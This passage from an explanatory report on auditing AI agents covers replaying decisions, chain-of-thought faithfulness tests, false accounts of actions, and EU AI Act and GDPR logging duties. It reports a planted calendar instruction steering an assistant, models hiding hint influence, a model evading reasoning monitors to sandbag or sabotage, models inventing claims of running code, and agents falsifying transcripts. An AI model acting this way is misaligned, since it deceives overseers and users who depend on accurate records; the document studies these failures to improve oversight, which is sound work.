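*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, explains why an answer key is hard to make. The runtime can log that a calendar result was in the model's input when it wrote the email. But even a detailed log can't show that the email would have been different without that result, because the agent never ran without it. Establishing this requires rerunning the agent without the result, or tracking how data flows through the agent while it works. Someone has to judge separately whether the result justified the email. The survey treats the agent's own claim that it relied on a source as the weakest evidence.

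Wang and colleagues conclude that a company on a limited budget should log each step and spend the rest on the ability to rerun decisions, rather than record every token. This seems right for the sales team's copy, since a token-level log would contain the same planted line and still not show whether that line affected the decision.

People who label the same run can also reasonably disagree, for example about whether a passage the agent read but didn't need counts as a dependency. Wang and colleagues suggest accepting any graph from an agreed set, or giving less weight to links that fewer people drew. Another option is to keep only the links needed to explain the output in reruns, but they admit this loses information when there was more than one sufficient cause. If Priya had also given the assistant a standing instruction to copy in the sales team, removing either instruction alone would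 not change the output, and a minimal graph could leave out the planted one.

### Rerunning a decision

To test whether the planted line mattered, an investigator could delete it and run the assistant again. For this she needs everything the model received. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, describes TRACE, a software package for experiments of this kind, and the data it saves make a good checklist:

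- the system prompt and the complete context before each model call
- the request as the runtime sent it to the provider
- every tool definition and tool call
- the memories about the user, and how the runtime selected and inserted them
- changes to files in the agent's workspace
- the model name requested and the name the provider reported.

She would also need the settings, such as the reasoning effort and the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words. Few business customers have all this. Anthropic's transcripts of Cowork sessions omit several of these items, so Priya's employer couldn't use a transcript to repeat the errand faithfully.

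The rerun also mustn't send a second email, and the calendar will have changed since the first run. TRACE can return fixed results in place of live tools. Vispute and Kadam propose the same for AERs under the name "mock replay", mainly to see whether a new model would reach the same verdict on old incidents. The method has no saved result to return when the new run makes a call that the original didn't.

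Even with everything saved, the output may differ. Models normally choose their words partly at random, and Hagar cites research showing that the output of hosted models can vary even at settings meant to prevent this. One different word early on can change the tool calls that follow.

The provider may also have changed the model. In a comment that Willison (2025) reproduces, Ted Sanders of OpenAI says the company never silently changes the model it offers developers under an existing name, except for chatgpt-4o-latest. An investigator who saved only the name chatgpt-4o-latest couldn't be sure of getting the same model again.

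A single rerun therefore proves little, and Hagar ran each of his conditions ten times, for 3,000 runs in all. He asked six models five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, keeping the same ten search results for each question and varying what the agent remembered about the user. When the agent remembered that the user liked a certain publisher, that publisher was 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. An unrelated memory, that the user kept a houseplant, had no detectable effect.

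With a memory naming a right-leaning publisher, GPT-6 Astra put that publisher among its first three sources in 78% of answers, compared with 24% without any memory. If the memory never led the model to drop the publisher, it was the reason the publisher appeared there in 54 of every 78 such answers, or about 69%. From these reruns, an investigator looking at one of those answers could conclude that the memory probably affected the choice of sources, but couldn't be certain.

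Testing a whole graph this way takes many runs. The logs that Wu and colleagues labelled average about 23 dependencies each. Ten runs with each dependency removed, plus ten unchanged runs for comparison, would make 240 runs per log. That may be worth doing for an email at the centre of a lawsuit, but not for every email.

### How often stated reasons leave out an influence

Researchers use a similar method to test the chain of thought. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. This test produced the 2025 figures that a Claude Code user quoted to Cherny, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

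*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by hint, averaging 53.9% across the models for hints that appealed to the user's or an expert's opinion and 35.5% for "consistency" hints.

These percentages are imprecise because they depend on how answers are classified. When Young earlier applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 answers that a hint had changed, the rates differed by up to 12.9 points. The tests also use exam questions with planted hints, so they don't measure the error rate of an assistant that manages a calendar.

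Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Nobody has shown that assistants behave the same way with calendar text. If they do, they would be least likely to mention planted instructions that look helpful, such as one to keep the sales team informed.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the measure and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Its experiments use models with three to eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The objection has some merit, because a short explanation always leaves out some influences and can be incomplete without being false. But it doesn't help an investigator much, because she can't learn about the planted line from reasoning that omits it, even if the rest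 is accurate.

An agent's stated reasons can still be useful evidence. Young cites work by Baker and colleagues, who argue that a chain of thought can help people monitor a model even if it doesn't fully match the computation. Wijk and colleagues' conclusion that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer depends on such evidence. Any reason an agent states is worth following up, but auditors can't rule out other reasons just because the text doesn't mention them.

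### Who gets to read the reasoning

Many users never see the full text of a model's reasoning. OpenAI says o1, its first reasoning model, can produce a long chain of thought before it responds. Since releasing o1 in 2024, OpenAI has withheld the raw text from ChatGPT users and shown them a model-written summary. A summary can leave out a sentence that an investigator needs, and she can't check it against the original.

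Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the influence and suppress it in the answer. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who has only the answer is much less likely to find out about the hint.

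OpenAI reads its models' reasoning to look for misbehaviour, but its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this works less well for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests with that instruction, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor.

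Future models may write down less of their reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes safety experts' concern about Astra's looped design, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more work without producing text. The experts feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. They weren't necessarily saying that Astra itself was harder to monitor.

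Some of the relevant computation may already be missing from the text. In its safety report on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic says that in a small share of training episodes, the model's internal activity showed it reasoning about how it would be graded without writing that reasoning down. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum post, argues that some of the report's verdicts are therefore more confident than its methods justify.

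Training can also make the text less honest. If a developer rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write such reasoning without changing how it behaves. Anthropic (2025) says that with Claude Opus 4.5 it continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. The same risk applies to the intent field in an AER, which the model writes for people who will assess its work. Rewarding an agent for convincing entries would make them less useful as evidence.

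### False accounts of actions

Assistants can also be wrong about what they did, which is easier to prove. In April 2025 the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so. When users challenged it, it defended the claim with invented details, in one case claiming to have run the code on a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. Transluce suggested this might happen partly because the model no longer had access to its reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, it had to come up with an explanation that fitted the conversation.

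OpenAI has replaced o3 several times since then, so Transluce's results are little evidence of how often current models give false accounts of their actions. But such accounts haven't disappeared. The agent that named Montreal after searching Ashburn misreported its own call even though the tool worked and returned a real result. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went further and falsified parts of their transcripts.

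An investigator can check a claimed action without knowing the model's reasons. If Priya's assistant says it has told the client about Friday, the runtime's log and the mail service's log can show whether it did. But those logs can't show whether the assistant's stated reason for an action is true, such as its claim that it copied in the sales team because Priya would have wanted it to.

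## The EU AI Act and data protection law: who must keep logs and for how long

Priya's employer can compare the runtime's log with the mail service's log only if both logs still exist. For most assistants, no EU law requires companies to keep such logs. The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, and these duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to almost any company's log of what an assistant did, and it limits what the company may keep.

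### The duties in the AI Act

The Act distinguishes providers, which put an AI system on the market under their own name, from deployers, which use one in their work. If Priya's employer buys an assistant from Anthropic, Anthropic is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Priya is neither. Someone who uses an assistant at home is also neither, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

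| Provision | Who must act | Duty for high-risk systems | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |

The European Commission's online copy of *Article 12* lists three purposes for the logs: to help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to let the provider monitor the system after its release, and to let the deployer monitor it in use.

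Articles 19 and 26(6) require logs to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Microsoft keeps Copilot audit entries for up to 180 days on its cheaper licences, which is one to four days short of six months. An employer that relied on those entries for a high-risk agent would have to export them.

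The retention duties also cover only the logs each company controls. The calendar and mail services hold the most independent records of Priya's errand, but they are neither providers nor deployers of her assistant, so the Act doesn't require them to keep those records. Companies have to keep only the logs the system generates, so if a provider designs it to log less, both the provider and its customers have less to keep.

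These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation of July 2026, known as the Omnibus, postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

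A provider that lawfully puts a system on the market before the cut-off date can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. This exemption makes sense for a machine whose design stays fixed for years. For an agent whose provider replaces the underlying model every few months, how long the exemption lasts depends on which updates count as significant.

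### Which assistants are high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses. Most of what an office assistant does isn't on the list, but a general assistant can also be used for tasks that the list covers.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose, and the system as high-risk, if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the provider's advertising or examples promoted it.

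Read literally, this would cover many assistants now on sale, since they can rank job applicants and their makers advertise them for all kinds of work. The guidelines are a consultation draft and wouldn't be binding even in final form, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. But providers have good reason to check their marketing against the guidelines.

### The meeting assistant

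Moving Thursday's meeting to Friday is not a use listed in Annex III. The closest comparison is probably shift scheduling. *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, reports that the Commission treats shift-scheduling algorithms as presumptively high-risk. These algorithms decide when people work, whereas Priya's assistant moved one meeting because she told it to.

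If the provider sells the assistant for calendars and email and clearly excludes the sensitive uses, the Act requires no log of the meeting errand, and Priya's employer could keep none. If the provider sells the same software as a helper for any task, the whole system would be high-risk under the draft guidelines. Because the classification applies to the system, the logging duties would then cover the errand too, although Article 12 requires only traceability appropriate to the system's purpose.

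Whether a record of Priya's email exists depends on the provider's brochure, which is odd because the risk to her client is the same either way.

### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose a company has an agent that reads job applications from a mailbox, looks up each candidate online, scores them, and emails rejections to those with the lowest scores. This agent is much more likely to count as high-risk under the Act. Simmons & Simmons' *EU AIA draft guidelines on high-risk* (2026) gives the relevant entry in Annex III, which includes systems intended to "analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates".

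Having a recruiter approve the rejections wouldn't necessarily change this. According to Angene (2026), *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a person makes the final decision. The Act has an exception for narrow or preparatory tasks, but it doesn't cover systems that profile people, and scoring candidates on their skills and work history almost certainly counts as profiling.

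So from December 2027 the agent's provider would have to build in logging, and both companies would have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Whether six months is enough depends partly on how long a rejected candidate has to complain. In Germany, an applicant normally has two months to raise a discrimination claim with the employer and three more to sue. In France the limit is five years, so an employer that deleted its logs after six months could still face a claim for another four and a half years.

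The company might instead use a general assistant whose provider prohibits its use for hiring. According to the draft guidelines, a deployer can take on the provider's obligations by changing a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If the HR department pastes applications into the assistant and asks for a ranking, the company could therefore become responsible for logging in software it can't modify.

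### What counts as an event

Article 12 prescribes specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, so it sets no such list for the hiring agent. Logs of biometric identification must show when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

For every other system, the provider has to work out which "events" are relevant to the Act's purposes. The article doesn't mention tool calls, their arguments, their results or who approved them, and it doesn't require tamper evidence. An employer could hardly monitor an agent that rejects people by email without a log of the emails, so there's a good argument that the log must include at least some tool calls. But if the agent opened a candidate's social media profile before scoring her, the Act doesn't settle whether the log must include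 the address of that page. A candidate who suspects discrimination would want to know which pages the agent opened.

Technical standards could fill in the details. Once the Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the first such standard for high-risk AI providers' quality management became applicable on 14 October 2026. Standards for logging are further behind. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June, and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, had just gone out for comment.

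*EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German engineering association VDE, describes earlier drafts. The ISO draft covers routine operation, automated checks and human interventions. Logs should include failed operations, retries, fallbacks and how the system recovered, along with times, component identifiers and, where privacy allows, user identifiers. Under those rules, a log of Priya's errand would show a failed first attempt at the calendar change, which might never appear in the chat. The draft doesn't require a fixed format, so two vendors could both comply and still produce logs that an investigator can't easily combine.

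*AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, has clauses on choosing which events to log, storage, log protection and privacy. None of its headings mentions tool calls or agents, so a provider would presumably cover them through its own risk analysis. Even if someone raised the omission during the consultation, the first edition might not correct it, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let some AI standards skip the final vote after a favourable consultation and to address the comments in the next version.

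*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even complete logs of tool calls, inputs and outputs would fall short of Article 12 where people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over who was supposed to do what, or to a person failing to exercise oversight. This is a fair worry for the hiring agent. A log might show that a recruiter approved 40 rejections, but not that she did so in one minute without opening an application. Recording which applications she opened, and for how long, would help. But the paper's reading of the law goes further than the text clearly supports, and following it would mean much closer surveillance of the recruiter.

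### What the GDPR makes companies delete

The log of Priya's errand contains her name, the client's email address and the meeting's attendee list, all of which are personal data. The Omnibus leaves the GDPR's rules on such data in place. A company needs a lawful basis for keeping the log. It may hold only the data necessary for a stated purpose (data minimisation), and must delete or anonymise that data when the purpose no longer requires it (storage limitation).

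The AI Act will provide a reason to keep the hiring agent's logs, but not those of an ordinary meeting assistant. For the assistant's logs, Priya's employer would probably rely on its legitimate interest in investigating mistakes, and would have to weigh that against the privacy of everyone in the log. It could easily justify keeping the tool name, time and event number for a year, but keeping the full text of every email the assistant read would be much harder to defend. A metadata-only default like Cowork's fits the GDPR well, although an investigator would not have the recipient's address.

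The GDPR gives companies reasons to keep logs as well as to delete them. Companies must be able to show that they comply, and they normally have 72 hours to report a data breach after becoming aware of it. After an attack like ShadowLeak, an employer with no record of which messages the agent had read would struggle to say whose data had leaked.

A mailbox agent makes the problem worse because most of the data belongs to other people. If Priya's assistant searches her mail for the client's address, the results might include a colleague's sick note and a supplier's bank details. A runtime that stores tool results then keeps a second copy of both. Deleting the original emails doesn't delete the copies, and the colleague, who has never used the assistant, probably doesn't know that a copy of the sick note exists.

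The colleague can ask the company to erase the data. The company can refuse if an EU or national law obliges it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. For a high-risk system, the six-month rule may allow it to refuse. For the meeting assistant, the employer would usually have to comply. A hash chain complicates erasure, which is why the Agent Audit Trail draft includes tombstones. It is simpler to store message text separately from the log, with an earlier deletion date.

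### Asking for the log

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The organisation has one month to answer, or up to three if the request is complex. Employees can use this right to request records that otherwise only their employer can see. For example, an employee who denies having approved an email can request the telemetry events that carry their address, including the one that shows who or what allowed the tool call. Someone with a personal subscription sends the request to the assistant's provider.

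In a 2023 case, the Court of Justice applied this right to logs of who had viewed personal data. A customer and former employee of the Finnish bank Pankki S wanted to know who had looked at his data. The Court held that he was entitled to know when and why employees had consulted it, but generally not their names. By the same reasoning, the colleague with the sick note could probably ask when and why the company's assistant had read it. Naming an assistant wouldn't raise the concern for employees' privacy that made the Court cautious about names.

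The right has limits that affect investigations. A copy must not harm other people's rights, so the employer might have to black out the client's messages in Priya's copy. The right also covers only data that still exists, and under the GDPR's preamble, organisations should not keep personal data just to answer possible requests. If the telemetry is deleted after 30 days and Priya asks on day 40, she cannot get a copy of it.

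### The order to keep deleted chats

In 2025, OpenAI faced a conflict between keeping logs and deleting them. The New York Times had sued it for copyright infringement, and the newspaper and other publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might be deleting the evidence. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, of the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

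OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, but a court order required it to keep them indefinitely for users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and for most developers. The order exempted Enterprise and Edu customers, as well as developers with a zero data retention agreement. OpenAI objected that this forced it to break its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

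The order also raised a legal problem over European users' data. An American court order is not an obligation under EU law or a member state's law, so it didn't by itself give OpenAI the GDPR's exemption for legal duties. OpenAI could have cited the exemption for legal claims, but that covers only data a claim needs, and the order included millions of conversations with no connection to the Times.

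In October, Wang approved an agreement between the two sides that ended OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats as of 26 September 2025, about four and a half months after the order. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside and continue preserving chats from certain accounts that the publishers had identified. In a separate dispute over evidence, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified chats, a decision Stein upheld in January 2026.

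So a company that promises to delete an assistant's logs after 30 days can't guarantee that it will, and pressing "delete" doesn't guarantee it either. The order concerned chats, but a mailbox agent's transcripts would expose more because they can contain messages from people who never agreed to any provider's terms.

### Records for the person using the agent

The Act's logs serve the provider and the deployer, and national authorities can demand them from a provider. Article 12's purposes do not include letting Priya see what her assistant did. A rejected job applicant may have a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision, but that right does not include reading the log.

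The 2026 Singapore Consensus starts with something closer to the user, an inspection interface that it asks developers to build. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) cite as an example OpenAI's proposed "action ledger", which a user could check afterwards instead of approving every step. Such a ledger would have suited the programmers who wanted Claude Code to name the files it read, provided it listed the file names and not just a count.

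The guidance also recommends that developers log more than Article 12 requires, including the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Recording that influence is difficult because nobody can yet extract it reliably from a log. Deployers are supposed to add alerts and a way to detect tampering. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep their records consistent.

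Bengio and colleagues write that regulators are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. This overstates EU law, because automatic logging is the only one of these features that Article 12 clearly requires. The Singapore guidance is voluntary, but staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among its more than 100 contributors, which makes it harder for those companies to call a user-facing log unreasonable.

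An interface for the user still wouldn't help the client who received the email about Friday. The client's best way to see the log is probably a GDPR request to Priya's employer, but the employer only has to answer from the records it has kept.
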